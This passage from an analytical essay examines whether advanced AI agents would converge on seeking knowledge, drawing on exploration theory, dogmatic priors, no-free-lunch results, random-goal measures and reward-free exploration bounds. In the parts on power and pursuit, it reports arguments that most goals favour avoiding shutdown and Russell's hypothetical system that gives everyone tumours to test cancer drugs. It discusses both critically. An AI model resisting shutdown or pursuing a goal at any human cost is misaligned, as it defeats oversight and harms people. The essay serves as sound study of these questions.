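Noise makes exploring less attractive. If the spread and the noise are both 2, an agent that has to commit after one trial pull needs a lifetime of at least 7 pulls, instead of 4, for the trial to be worthwhile. If the noise is 20, an agent with ten pulls should never try the second arm, even though that arm is better in 31% of lifetimes. The agent would gain a lot from knowing which kind of lifetime it is in, but it can't find out in ten pulls. Lange and Sprekeler conclude that fixed behaviour is best both when tasks vary too little for learning to matter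 and when learning would matter a great deal but takes too long.

### Trained networks near the boundary

That analysis describes an ideal agent that knows all three variables. To test whether ordinary training finds the same policies, Lange and Sprekeler used meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on many tasks so that it learns how to learn a new one. Their agents were recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. At each pull, a network received its previous action, the reward that followed and the time. Its connections did not change within a lifetime, so anything it learned about the machine had to be stored in its memory.

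To measure exploration, the researchers tested the trained networks on machines whose second arm always had a mean of −1, and counted how often each network pulled that arm. The results matched the theory. Networks that had trained on widely varying machines with little noise tried the second arm and then settled on one of the two. Networks from the other regime stayed with the safe arm, even on machines where the second arm was better. The boundary between the regimes also shifted with the lifetime.

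Close to the boundary, the results were less consistent. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their random starting conditions, on a combination of spread and noise for which exploring was slightly better in theory. Some never pulled the second arm, while others explored it by widely varying amounts. At the boundary, exploring properly and not exploring are equally good, and a little exploration is worse than either, so training can settle on either policy. Further from the boundary, all 1,000 networks behaved alike.

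Some networks did not explore even though their task prior favoured it, which matters for the claim that nearly every agent will acquire knowledge. But these networks lost little, because exploring and not exploring had almost the same expected reward under those priors. When exploring was clearly better, training reliably produced networks that explored.

An experiment in a maze gave a similar result with more than two policies. The maze held a small reward in a fixed place, a medium reward in one of five possible places and a large reward in one of eleven. After each reward, the agent returned to the start. Networks trained with short lifetimes went to the small reward repeatedly, those with longer lifetimes searched for the medium reward, and those with the longest searched for the large one. Networks trained with one lifetime did worse when tested with much longer or shorter ones, so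 an agent can keep acting on a prior that no longer fits its circumstances.

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, varied how long a task lasts before a new one replaces it. They trained a three-billion-parameter language model on a three-armed slot machine, with the machine's payouts as the only reward and no bonus for exploring. They scored it on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is always choosing the best arm. The model scored 0.70 when each machine lasted an average of 30 rounds, 0.51 at 10 rounds, and 0.33 at 3 rounds. With a new machine every round, it scored 0.04, which is indistinguishable from random play.

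Rentschler and Roberts take this as evidence that exploration disappears when tasks don't recur. The score is better evidence that the *benefit* of exploring disappears, because when the machine changes every round, no policy can beat random play on average, whether or not it explores. The model also learned from records of random play, so it didn't have to discover for itself that unfamiliar arms are worth trying.

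### Dogmatic priors

In Lange and Sprekeler's problem, a long enough life always makes exploring worthwhile, but this depends on the agent having a reasonable prior. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that even an ideal agent may never explore if its prior is bad enough.

Their agent is AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of a perfectly intelligent agent. AIXI gives a probability above zero to every environment that a computer program could generate. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Its definition puts no limit on computation, so no computer could run it, and its failures can't come from a lack of computing power.

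Leike and Hutter begin with any routine a computer could follow, however pointless. They then describe an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent keeps to the routine, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first departure, an outcome they call "hell". The dogmatic prior puts nearly all its weight on this environment and spreads the rest over all the others, as an ordinary prior would.

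Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the remainder is about 1%. Any departure from the routine then has about a 99% chance of leading to hell, so its expected value is less than 0.01 even if the agent would otherwise get the maximum reward for the rest of its life. If the routine gives a reward of 0.02, the agent will stick to it.

Experience never corrects this prior. As long as the agent keeps to its routine, it would observe exactly the same things in the environment with the hell as in the normal ones, so the probability it assigns to hell doesn't change. The only way to test for hell is to depart from the routine, which the agent has an overwhelming reason not to do. It can learn to predict the results of its routine perfectly and remain completely wrong about everything else. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which assumes that gathering information does no harm, because the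 agent expects this experiment to be disastrous.

With a dogmatic prior, an agent can stay forever with any slot machine arm that pays something, or keep repeating any loop that yields some reward. When predicting a sequence of zeros and ones, it can keep getting only a third right, though random guessing would get half. Leike and Hutter note that suitable reweighting can make Bayesian agents other than AIXI dogmatic too. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the construction by giving each environment a far more probable twin that punishes departures from a given policy.

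Ergodic environments are an important exception. In these, the agent can always get back to where it was, so no mistake is permanent. If each state also contains everything relevant to what happens next, and the agent looks ever further ahead, a Bayes-optimal agent eventually learns to act as well as possible. So the difficulty comes largely from the possibility of irreversible harm. One solution is to force the agent to explore, but Leike and Hutter point out that the agent would then have to take actions it believes to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

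Dogmatic priors seem to be only a limited objection to the expectation that advanced AI will seek knowledge. Nobody would choose one on purpose, and Leike and Hutter call the priors in their proofs unnatural, though they also report that no satisfactory definition of a natural prior exists. Milder versions seem quite possible, for instance in a system whose training punished every departure from procedure. But a real agent can often test a fear without taking the action it fears. For example, a machine that believes the island's interior is one large bog can throw a stone into it, or watch whether another machine sinks.

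The dogmatic prior also shows that a broad prior can prevent all exploration. AIXI's prior is as broad as possible in the sense that it rules out nothing a computer could generate. A prior favours exploration when it is broad in a different sense, giving substantial probability to outcomes in which the agent would want to act differently.

### Why real problems have to be special

The no-free-lunch theorems describe a prior under which an agent learns nothing from experience about what it hasn't yet seen. Wolpert (2020) points out in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that if every landscape is equally likely, a method that always heads downhill finds low ground no faster than one that always heads uphill. Under the same prior, a machine that has surveyed one valley knows nothing about the next. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*,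 showed that the result holds exactly when shuffling a landscape's heights among its locations never changes its probability. An island with hills and beaches would have to be just as likely as the same island with every square metre moved at random. They argue that practical problems are unlikely to meet this kind of condition. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, add evidence from real datasets. They compressed the labels far below the size that random labels would need, and found that networks designed for images also worked on tables of flight delays and advertising clicks.

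Wolpert accepts that real problems are not uniformly distributed but argues that this alone does not show which method is better. For every distribution on which one method beats another, there is one on which it loses, so anyone defending a method must still argue that the real distribution favours it. A general preference for simplicity may not be enough. In *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) proved that if simple problems are more likely than complex ones, some search methods beat random search, but that under weak assumptions no method a computer could run beats it by much. Learning has to rely on more specific regularities, such as rivers running downhill and staying in the same place from one day to the next.

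Premise 1, that the right amount of exploration depends on the prior, is therefore true, and neither intelligence nor a long life removes the dependence. A broad prior and a long life both favour learning, but whether advanced AI systems will have them depends on the world and on how people build and use the systems. The argument applies only where there is something worth learning, there is enough time to use it, and a failed experiment is seldom fatal. Most large, long-running projects probably meet these conditions, but a machine that works for one afternoon in a warehouse whose floor plan it already has does not, whatever its goal.

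## What it means for nearly all goals to favour knowledge

Even where there is something worth learning and time to use it, an agent gains from learning only if its goal makes the knowledge relevant to what it does. The argument therefore needs a way to measure what share of goals would gain. Counting doesn't settle this, because there are infinitely many possible goals, and shares of an infinite set can depend on the order in which its members are listed. For example, half of the whole numbers are even in the usual order, but only a third are if two odd numbers follow each even one (2, 1, 3, 4, 5, 7, 6, 9, 11 and so on), although both lists include every number. "Nearly all goals" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a goal distribution, and that choice can determine whether the claim is true.

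### Tables of random utilities

The simplest distribution treats a goal as a table of utilities, with a row for each of *n* acts and a column for each of *m* possible states of the world, and puts an independent random number in every cell. Suppose the agent can learn the true state for free. As in Good's theorem, this is worth something unless one act is best in every state. An act has a 1/*n* chance of being best in any one state, and so a 1/*n*ᵐ chance of being best in all of them. Any of the *n* acts might turn out that way, so the share of goals for which the information has positive value is

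$$1-n\cdot\frac{1}{n^m}=1-n^{1-m}$$

| Acts | States | Share of goals that gain | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 5 | 93.75% | 0.09 |
| 10 | 2 | 90% | 0.10 |
| 10 | 5 | 99.99% | 0.21 |

The average gains assume that the states are equally likely and that utilities are uniform between 0 and 1. With two acts and two states, an agent that knows the state gets the larger of two random utilities, which is 0.667 on average. An agent that doesn't know the state picks the act with the higher average utility, which yields 0.617 on average. Knowing the state is therefore worth 0.05 on average. For half of the goals it adds nothing, so for the other half it adds 0.1 on average.

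The share of goals that favour knowledge approaches 100% much faster than the gain from knowledge grows. The formula counts a goal however little the information helps it, so if acquiring the information took even a few resources, some of those goals would no longer favour it.

### What the independence assumption does

Independence means that knowing an agent's preference between two acts in one state doesn't help predict its preference in another. Real preferences often carry over between states. For example, a machine that can't climb steep ground will choose the flatter valley wherever the ore is. Suppose there are two acts and two states, and the advantage of one act over the other follows a normal distribution in each state, with a correlation of *ρ* between the states. The information then changes the best act for a share arccos(*ρ*)/π of goals. This share is 50% when the correlation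 is 0, as before, but 33% at 0.5 and 14% at 0.9.

Dependence between utilities can also raise the share of goals that favour knowledge. Suppose ore lies under either a northern or a southern valley, and a machine's goal concerns only whether it finds ore. Digging north when the ore is in the north then has the same utility as digging south when the ore is in the south. Every such goal, including the goal of avoiding ore, gains from knowing where the ore is, unless it is indifferent to ore. Setting aside indifferent goals, the share is 100%, still with two acts and two states.

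Assuming independent utilities also makes every fact relevant to most goals. If ten yes-or-no facts describe the island, one of them being whether a certain pebble is white, there are 1,024 possible states. With ten acts and independent utilities, an agent that learned only the pebble's colour would find that the best act depended on it for 90% of goals, because each act's average utility over the 512 states with a white pebble is independent of its average over the other 512. The average gain is only about 0.006, but a measure on which one pebble's colour matters to nine goals in ten is a poor model of what real agents want. The 99.99% in the table also assumes independent utilities.

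### Gallow's random desires

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, the published version of the draft *Instrumental Convergence?*, tests Bostrom's thesis with a similar measure. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and supposes that we know nothing about its final goals. Each possible world is assigned a number for how well it satisfies Sia's desires. Gallow calls the desires randomly sampled if we expect every world to satisfy Sia equally well, our uncertainty about each number is symmetric around that expectation, and learning how much Sia values some worlds gives us no information about the others.

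Gallow also sets a deliberately low bar for convergence. In a choice among *n* acts, an act counts as a convergent means if Sia has a better than 1/*n* chance of choosing it. An act can pass this test and still be unlikely. He compares this to asking someone to pick a number between one and a billion. People prefer round numbers, so 500,000,000 is more likely than 456,034, but few people would pick either.

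His worlds are detailed enough to include Sia's own choice, so no two acts lead to the same world. He includes the choice because a real agent may care about what it does as well as what results. For example, an agent that wants digits of pi might prefer not to interrupt its calculations.

Gallow's first probabilistic result is that, for any two acts, Sia is as likely to prefer the first to the second as the reverse. So Sia is as likely to prefer not looking at a free map as looking at it. In the table of random utilities, free information never hurts because the table attaches no utility to looking itself, whereas a random desire over Gallow's worlds is as likely to be against looking as in favour of it. Good's theorem doesn't apply to such desires, for the same reason that it doesn't apply to the reader who wants to enjoy a novel's suspense.

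With three or more acts, the odds of being chosen can differ, and Gallow's first bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose one act leads to a single known world and another to any of four worlds with equal probability. The second act's expected utility is an average of four independent utilities, so it varies only half as much from one possible Sia to another. (In general, if every world's utility follows the same normal distribution, the variation is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities.) The first act is therefore more often far better or far worse than average. Sia chooses the act with the highest expected utility, so acts with more variation are more likely to be chosen. The effect can be modest. In Gallow's illustration, the probabilities of choosing each of three acts are about 38%, 33% and 29%. He also proves that with *n* acts, none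 has a probability below 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 25% for three.

Gallow denies that cognitive enhancement is among the convergent means. An agent that makes itself more intelligent can't foresee what it will then choose, so enhancement seems to leave more to chance, and the first bias would count slightly against it. In his example, an agent's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible, and making itself more intelligent would only delay it. This is a good counterexample to the claim that every goal favours enhancement, but the agent can still have reason to acquire simpler kinds of knowledge. It should check which shop is open, for instance, if checking takes a second and a wasted trip takes ten minutes.

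The second bias is towards keeping one's desires. In Gallow's example, Sia can keep its desires and later choose between two prizes, or change them so that it will certainly choose the first prize. Keeping them is better if either of two worlds is better than the one world that changing them leads to. If the three worlds have the same distribution of values, the chance of that is two in three. However, *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow's example matters for knowledge because his third bias also depends on comparing one world with the better of two.

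### When the agent can learn first

The third bias is towards choices that lead to more choices later. It appears only in sequences of decisions, and philosophers disagree about how a rational agent should handle them. A "sophisticated" agent predicts what it will want to do at each later stage and chooses now with that in mind. A "resolute" agent picks the best overall plan and sticks to it.

Gallow illustrates the difference with a variant of Newcomb's problem. Sia wants only paperclips. A perfect predictor has already given it 100 paperclips if she foresaw that it would hand one back at the second stage, and none otherwise. At the first stage, Sia can give up 90 paperclips to avoid hearing which prediction she made. If Sia follows evidential decision theory and hears the prediction, it will see no reason to hand one back. A sophisticated Sia foresees this, so it gives up 90 paperclips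 to stay ignorant, then hands one back and is left with 9. A resolute Sia hears the prediction, hands one back anyway and keeps 99. Gallow notes that an agent able to bind its later self, as Ulysses did, would behave like the resolute one.

Resolute and sophisticated agents mostly make the same choices, except in cases involving predictors. Suppose Sia sees a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are ten prizes and each is equally likely to be Sia's favourite, the probability that Sia waits on the first day is nine in ten. A resolute Sia chooses among ten plans, only one of which takes the first prize. A sophisticated Sia takes the first prize only if it is better, by Sia's own desires, than the best of the other nine.

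Gallow does not apply this to information, but his assumptions allow it. Suppose Sia can either choose at once among *n* acts, or first find out which of *m* equally likely states is the true one and then choose among the same acts. Sia has *n* plans if it chooses at once and *n*ᵐ if it finds out first, because a plan can then name a different act for each state. With ten acts and five states, that is 10 plans against 100,000. Many of the plans overlap, so counting them somewhat overstates the odds that finding out first is best. But if Sia's desires are independent and normally distributed over every combination of act, state and whether it found out first, finding out first is best for about 58% of desires with two acts and two states, and for about 99% with ten acts and five states.

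These figures already account for desires against looking for its own sake, since the measure makes them as common as desires in favour of it. The figures also don't come merely from adding steps. If we replace the observation with a coin toss unrelated to the state, the odds return almost exactly to even. Sia could still plan one act for heads and another for tails, which adds choices, but the coin also adds chance, and the two biases cancel. Observing the true state adds choices without adding chance, because Sia faced that uncertainty anyway. So on Gallow's own assumptions, learning something relevant before acting is a convergent means, even if cognitive enhancement isn't. The calculation assumes that Sia can list the possible results in advance and that learning leaves every act available.

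A bias towards further choices can favour dangerous options. Gallow gives Sia a choice between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette, after which a surviving Sia gets the same choice again. If its desires are random, a resolute Sia is much more likely to play, because more plans begin that way. By the same reasoning, the measure would favour a dangerous experiment that leads to many further decisions over a safe one that leads to few. This result reflects the measure more than it reflects how any AI system would explore, because the measure gives Sia as much reason to care about its sequence of moves as about staying alive.

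In an online discussion of his draft, a critic objected that the results for single choices leave out the central idea of instrumental convergence, getting into a better position for later. The critic proposed a world that runs for a million steps, with 1,000 numbers describing its state at each step, and an agent with random desires over the world's whole history that value similar histories similarly. Most actions change a few of the numbers slightly, but some improve the agent's predictions, technology or resources, which makes everything it does afterwards more effective. The critic argued that for the vast majority of random desires, the best plan would begin with these improvements.

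He replied that he wasn't confident about what would happen in that world. More plans begin with the improvements, but those plans also leave more to chance. He had proved that any two complete plans are equally likely to be the better one. The critic answered that this is compatible with convergence. A particular plan of a million small changes and a particular plan that first improves technology and then makes 999,999 larger changes may be equally likely to be the better one. Even so, for almost every goal, the best of all the plans may begin with the improvement.

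The critic is right about the logic. In the game with ten prizes, the first prize has even odds against any other single prize, but it is the favourite only one time in ten. Whether a long-running world would restore convergence depends on how much the improvements add. If 99% of the histories an agent could bring about require better technology, and each history is equally likely to be its favourite, then 99% of goals favour starting with the technology. The critic described a long-running world but did not calculate this percentage for it. The critic's case for knowledge is strongest if the world's regularities last, because a better prediction method learned in the first hour then improves every later step.

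### From useful to pursued

Something can be useful to have without being worth getting. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because he values the wealth less than the time it would take, and he might fail. He warns that talk of what an agent "will be incentivised" to do blurs this distinction. It is easy to show that an agent would benefit from having something, and people then assume that the agent will try to get it. He adds that birthday candles are useful if having them has no downside, but nobody concludes that superintelligent machines will stock up on them.

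People leave much useful knowledge unlearned. Fluent Finnish would help most people with at least one of their goals, but very few set out to learn it. In the random-utility calculation, the agent gets the information without effort, so the calculation doesn't show that an agent would work to acquire it.

Some people reply that a superintelligence would learn so easily that the drawbacks of learning hardly matter. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the drawbacks will be small is assuming something about the agent's desires. This seems only partly right for knowledge. The hours and electricity needed to read a library are physical quantities, and a faster reader needs fewer hours whatever it wants. But how much the agent minds losing an hour depends on its goal, and the agent fetching milk minds every minute it loses.

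Thorstad gives a different reason for the gap, which is that agents usually have more than one goal. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Similarly, an agent that could learn a great deal by reading strangers' letters might leave them sealed because it values privacy. So knowing that information would benefit an agent isn't enough to predict how the agent will try to get it.

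Having a reason to acquire knowledge does not determine how far an agent would go to get it. Thorstad discusses an extreme example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a system with the goal of curing cancer as fast as possible gives tumours to every living person so that it can test millions of compounds at once. When Thorstad put the case to GPT-4o, a language model, it replied that it would refuse and gave moral reasons. He takes this as a sign that such systems are less prone to pursue a badly specified goal regardless of the consequences. A model's answer in a conversation is weak evidence of what an agent would do with real laboratories. Still, the claim about knowledge can be much more modest than the one about power, since even an agent that reads the manual before it starts work is acquiring knowledge.

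### Ranking options without knowing the goal

Tarsney asks when an observer who doesn't know an agent's goal can rank the agent's options in a way that predicts what it will choose. He treats a goal as a utility function over final outcomes, and makes weaker assumptions than Gallow about the probability distribution it is drawn from. The distribution must not favour one outcome over another, must not rule out any goal in advance, and must give zero probability to complete indifference. Tarsney doesn't assume that the utilities of different outcomes are independent, so the problem with the pebble doesn't affect his results.

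For Tarsney, an option's power depends on which lotteries it makes available. A lottery assigns a probability to every outcome. If one option offers every lottery another does and some more, an agent with a random goal is more likely to choose the first. If the first expands the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it.

Free information can never shrink the range, since the agent can always ignore it. In the two-valley example, suppose the only outcomes are finding ore and finding none. If the machine doesn't look from the hill first, its chance of finding ore is 50% whichever valley it chooses. If it does look, it can make that chance anything from 0 to 100%, so it will look whether it wants to find ore or avoid it. If outcomes also differed in the weather, a machine that cared only about rain would gain nothing from looking.

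Tarsney points out that an agent that strictly prefers the wider range will also accept some small risk to get it. This is a first step from showing that the wider range is useful to showing that an agent would pursue it, but we can't tell from the result how small the risk must be. He also accepts that real choices usually involve trade-offs, so one option rarely offers everything another does.

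He proves that where there are trade-offs, no ranking of all possible options predicts the choices of agents with random goals. Suppose there are ten equally likely outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it triple the odds of any single outcome, giving that outcome a probability of 25% and each of the others about 8%. An "easy to please" agent, for which nine outcomes are perfect and one is worthless, prefers to rule out the worthless one, because this raises its chance of a perfect outcome to 100%, compared with 92% from tripling. A "hard to please" agent, for which only one outcome is any good, prefers tripling, because this gives it a 25% chance of that outcome instead of 11%. An observer who doesn't know which kind of agent is more common can't say which option is more likely to be chosen.

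Knowledge is in one way easier to rank than power, because an agent can more often gain it without giving anything up. When that is possible, Blackwell's theorem implies that the agent can expect to do at least as well with the extra information as without it, whatever its goal. A similar guarantee holds for power gained without giving anything up. But someone who takes control of a river usually takes it from somebody else, who may fight back, while someone who copies a map leaves the owner with the original. Choices between knowing and not knowing are therefore more often close to Tarsney's ideal case.

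Different bodies of knowledge are no easier to rank than different kinds of power, because their usefulness depends on the machine's goal. On the island, a machine that can achieve its goal almost anywhere except in a bog would benefit more from a chart of the bogs than from a chart of a rare ore, but the ranking reverses for a machine that needs that ore.

### Which goals to count

A measure that treats all conceivable goals alike makes the share that gain from knowledge look largest, but that share depends on how finely someone describes the situation. Suppose the machine could dig in either valley with any of five shovels. If these count as ten acts with independent utilities, the share of goals that gain from knowing the state of the valleys rises from 50% to 90%, although hardly any real goal depends on which shovel the machine uses.

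Thorstad raises a related objection to a theorem about power by Turner and colleagues. Roughly, the theorem is that if you shuffle a goal's rewards among the possible states, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the option that leaves more states within reach as favour the alternative. This suggests that most goals favour avoiding shutdown, because a machine that is shut down stays in one state forever. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. Anyone who thinks a sensible agent would see no real difference between Dreamland and shutdown should put little trust in counting states, or in counting acts with different shovels.

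A measure weighted towards simple goals avoids some of this. If each goal in the example of ten facts about the island and ten possible acts depended on only two of the facts, with every pair equally likely, learning all ten facts would still help 99.9% of goals. But the share that would gain from learning the colour of the pebble would fall from 90% to 18%, because the pebble would matter to only one goal in five. Favouring simple goals therefore only slightly weakens the claim that some information helps nearly every goal, but greatly weakens the claim that any particular fact does. Some simple goals, such as staying still, require no new information. If these made up 30% of the distribution, at most 70% of goals could gain from learning anything. Simple goals with no upper limit, such as making as many paperclips as possible, would increase the share that gains, because there is nearly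 always more to learn about making paperclips.

Neither measure reflects how people make AI systems. Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that Sia's desires are a random sample, but he calls it a fair concern that training an agent for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task. Thorstad illustrates the point with a choice between helping an old woman across the street and robbing her. He values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. The reverse values are possible, but he could not easily have ended up with them, and adding blackmail and murder to his options would not make him more likely to become a criminal. Similarly, we can infer little about a trained agent from the number of conceivable goals that favour knowledge unless training could easily have produced those goals.

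Training could raise or lower the share of goals that favour knowledge. Developers who reward results in unfamiliar surroundings will tend to get systems whose goals are easier to achieve with new information. Those who reward exact obedience to a procedure may get systems whose goals hardly depend on the state of the world. Training can also turn a means into an end. Thorstad cites an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It came to value the keys as well, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. A system that always had to investigate before it earned a reward might come to value investigating for its own sake. Its knowledge-seeking would then be a final goal, so it would not be evidence that other goals favour knowledge.

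The tasks people assign are probably the most relevant distribution of goals for systems that follow instructions. People rarely settle every detail before asking for help, so most tasks leave the agent at least one fact to find out, such as which file contains the error or when the last train leaves. This supports the claim that nearly every goal benefits from some information. But people also supply much of what the agent needs, and many tasks take only minutes. Once an agent sent to fetch milk knows which shop is open and how to get there, learning most other things would only delay it.

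## Whether the same knowledge serves many goals

A machine that fetches milk can use the shop's opening hours, but a machine that looks for ore has no use for them and would benefit instead from a survey of the valleys. The claim that the *same* information helps nearly every goal therefore depends on knowledge that isn't specific to one task.

### General and local knowledge

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, distinguishes a world from the environments within it. Homes, restaurants and warehouses are environments in the physical world that share a structure but differ in their layouts and the objects they contain. Zhu argues that an agent meant to work in many environments should acquire reusable knowledge about objects, physics and the consequences of actions, then adapt it to the place and the task. Knowledge is general to the extent that it stays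 useful when the place and the task change. Knowing that water runs downhill, for example, is more general than local knowledge such as where a particular stream runs.

Physical regularities, such as how far a heavy load sinks into mud, affect almost anything an agent does in the physical world. How people and institutions behave matters to any goal that people can help or obstruct. An agent's own abilities matter to every plan it could make, because every plan consists of its own actions. Whether a machine is fetching sand or ore, it needs to know how steep a slope it can climb to tell which routes it can take. Knowing how to find things out, for instance how to read a map or which instruments to trust, helps an agent learn whatever else it needs to know.

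Suppose a world contains 1,000 facts and each goal depends on five of them, chosen at random. Any one fact then matters to only 0.5% of goals, and two random goals share at least one fact about 2.5% of the time. An agent that learned 100 facts before it received its goal would have a 41% chance of knowing at least one of the five it needed, but only about one chance in 110,000 of knowing all five.

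Now suppose that finding a fact takes an hour, but a method of looking facts up cuts this to six minutes. Every goal depends on five facts, so the method saves four and a half hours for each goal. If the method takes an hour to learn, every agent should learn it, even though hardly any two of them need the same facts.

The calculation assumes that one method works for all 1,000 facts. If each fact required its own instrument, the agents would have no common method to learn. But picking the five facts at random understates how much local knowledge agents would share, because some local facts, such as where on the island a machine can recharge, matter to many goals. If each goal depended on two of ten such facts and on three of the other 990, each of the ten would matter to 20% of goals and each of the others to 0.3%.

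An agent that can look facts up whenever it needs them, and remembers them afterwards, never saves time by learning them all in advance. Learning them in advance makes sense if the agent won't be able to look them up later.

### Exploring before the goal arrives

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much an agent must explore if it has to finish exploring before it learns its goal. In the exploration phase, the agent moves around an unfamiliar environment for a number of episodes, each *H* steps long, and records which states follow which actions. It receives no rewards. In the planning phase, it is given a reward function that scores every action in every state between 0 and 1. Using only its records, it must then compute a policy whose expected total reward is within a small margin *ε* of the best possible. This must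 hold even if an adversary picks the reward function to exploit whatever the agent failed to learn.

Wandering at random is a poor way to explore, because it can take exponentially long to reach a distant corner. The algorithm that Jin and colleagues propose has four steps:

1. The agent takes each state and each time step in turn, and pretends that the only reward is for being in that state at that time. An existing learning algorithm finds policies that get there, and on arrival the agent tries an action at random.
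2. The agent runs policies from this collection, picking one at random each time, and records what happens.
3. From the records, it estimates the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state.
4. When a reward function arrives, the agent plans as if those estimates were correct.

Some states are too hard to reach for this to work. In one of the paper's examples, even the best policy reaches one state only once in a million attempts, so the agent will probably never see what happens there. Jin and colleagues prove that the agent can ignore such states. Since no policy reaches them often, they add almost nothing to the total reward under any reward function.

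Let *S* be the number of states and *A* the number of actions. When *ε* is small, the algorithm needs a number of episodes proportional to *S*²*A*/*ε*², multiplied by a power of *H* and some logarithms. Jin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid the factor *S*². An agent that knows its reward function from the start needs a number of episodes proportional to *SA*/*ε*², so preparing for any reward takes about *S* times as much exploration.

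In *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, Steier (2025) surveys such bounds and works out when the extra exploration is worthwhile. Exploring separately for each of *k* known rewards takes about *k* times as long as exploring for one, while exploring once for all possible rewards takes about *S* times as long, where *S* is the number of states. General exploration is therefore faster once *k* exceeds roughly *S*. General knowledge would then not be worth the extra exploration for most agents, since even a small environment can have thousands of states.

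But that comparison uses the harshest version of the problem. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that also explores without seeing any rewards, but whose later reward functions don't depend on what it happened to record. The number of these functions may grow only as a polynomial in *S*, *A* and *H*, which still allows a great many. The extra factor of *S* then disappears, apart from logarithms and provided that *ε* is small enough:

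| What the agent must be ready for | Episodes of exploration, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|
| One reward function, known from the start | *SAH*³/*ε*² |
| Many reward functions, hidden but independent of the records | *SAH*³/*ε*² |
| Any reward function, even one an adversary picks after seeing the records | *S*²*AH*³/*ε*² |

Steier says the extra factor arises because the agent must cover every state that a later reward might single out. The result in the table's second row counts against this explanation, because only *S* × *H* reward functions single out one state at one time step, which is few enough for the smaller bound to apply. The factor seems to come from the adversary instead. For a reward function that is independent of the records, chance errors in the estimated probabilities mostly cancel out. An adversary who has seen the records can pick a reward for which the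 errors add up, and the agent can prevent this only by estimating all the probabilities much more precisely.

Developers don't usually choose an AI system's goals by looking for gaps in its knowledge, so the second row is probably more realistic. In that row, one round of exploration prepares the agent for many goals and takes hardly longer than preparing for one. This is fairly strong support for the claim that goals share useful knowledge. But the bounds describe the worst case. If a machine's known reward is on the beach where it landed, it hardly needs to explore, while a machine that must be ready for many rewards still has to cross the island.

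Shared structure further reduces the amount of general exploration needed. Steier reports bounds for environments in which *d* known features of a state and action linearly determine what happens next. The amount of exploration then depends on *d* and *H* but not on the number of states, which can be infinite. For example, if slope and soil determined how well a machine could move, it could learn about new ground from ground it had already crossed.

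The agent learns a set of transition probabilities for one environment. These are useful for every goal in that environment, but most of them don't apply elsewhere, so a machine that moved to another island would have to start again. The researchers, not the agent, also decide that the agent will explore. During the exploration phase, the agent has no goal that could give it a reason to explore.

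### What an agent that can do many tasks must know

Jin and colleagues show that good estimates of the transition probabilities, the probabilities that each action in each state leads to each next state, are enough for every goal. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove something close to the converse, that an agent that performs well enough across a wide range of goals must have such estimates, at least implicitly. They call these estimates a world model.

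The paper assumes an environment with finitely many states. The agent can always see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of each action's outcomes never change. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state, either at the next step or eventually. More complex goals put such sub-goals in a fixed order, and the number of sub-goals is the goal's depth. A goal may also offer alternatives. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine, through a series of steps that must all succeed, or find an engineer and report the fault. A robot that reliably picks the alternative more likely to work must have some information about each one's chances.

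The agent doesn't have to be perfect. If the best possible policy would achieve a goal with probability *q*, the agent must achieve it with a probability of at least (1 − *δ*)*q*, where *δ* is its maximum failure rate. It must meet this standard for every goal up to depth *n*. Theorem 1 then states that the agent's choices determine an estimate *P̂* of every transition probability *P*, with an error of at most

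$$|\hat P-P|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If an optimal agent can handle goals of depth 51, a probability of one half can be estimated to within 0.1. The same accuracy is possible with an agent that achieves only a quarter of the best possible success rate, if it can handle goals of depth 201. So even a rather unreliable agent must have an accurate world model if it can handle deep enough goals.

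The proof relies on giving the agent either-or goals and observing which alternative it picks. Suppose a machine has a 0.7 probability of landing dry each time it jumps a certain stream, and a researcher who doesn't know this number wants to infer it from the machine's choices. The researcher offers the machine two ways to succeed. It can press a red button and then land dry on at most *k* of ten jumps, or press a blue button and then land dry on more than *k*. The machine can't control how many jumps succeed, so its best option is to press the button for the more likely outcome.

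If *k* is 6, the chance of at most six dry landings is 35% and the chance of more than six is 65%, so an optimal machine presses blue. If *k* is 7, the chance of at most seven is 62%, so it presses red. By raising *k* until the machine switches buttons, the researcher learns that the median number of dry landings is seven, so the probability of a dry landing is near 0.7. Goals with a hundred jumps would give a more precise estimate. If the machine could guarantee only half the best success rate, it might switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the researcher would need more jumps to get the same precision.

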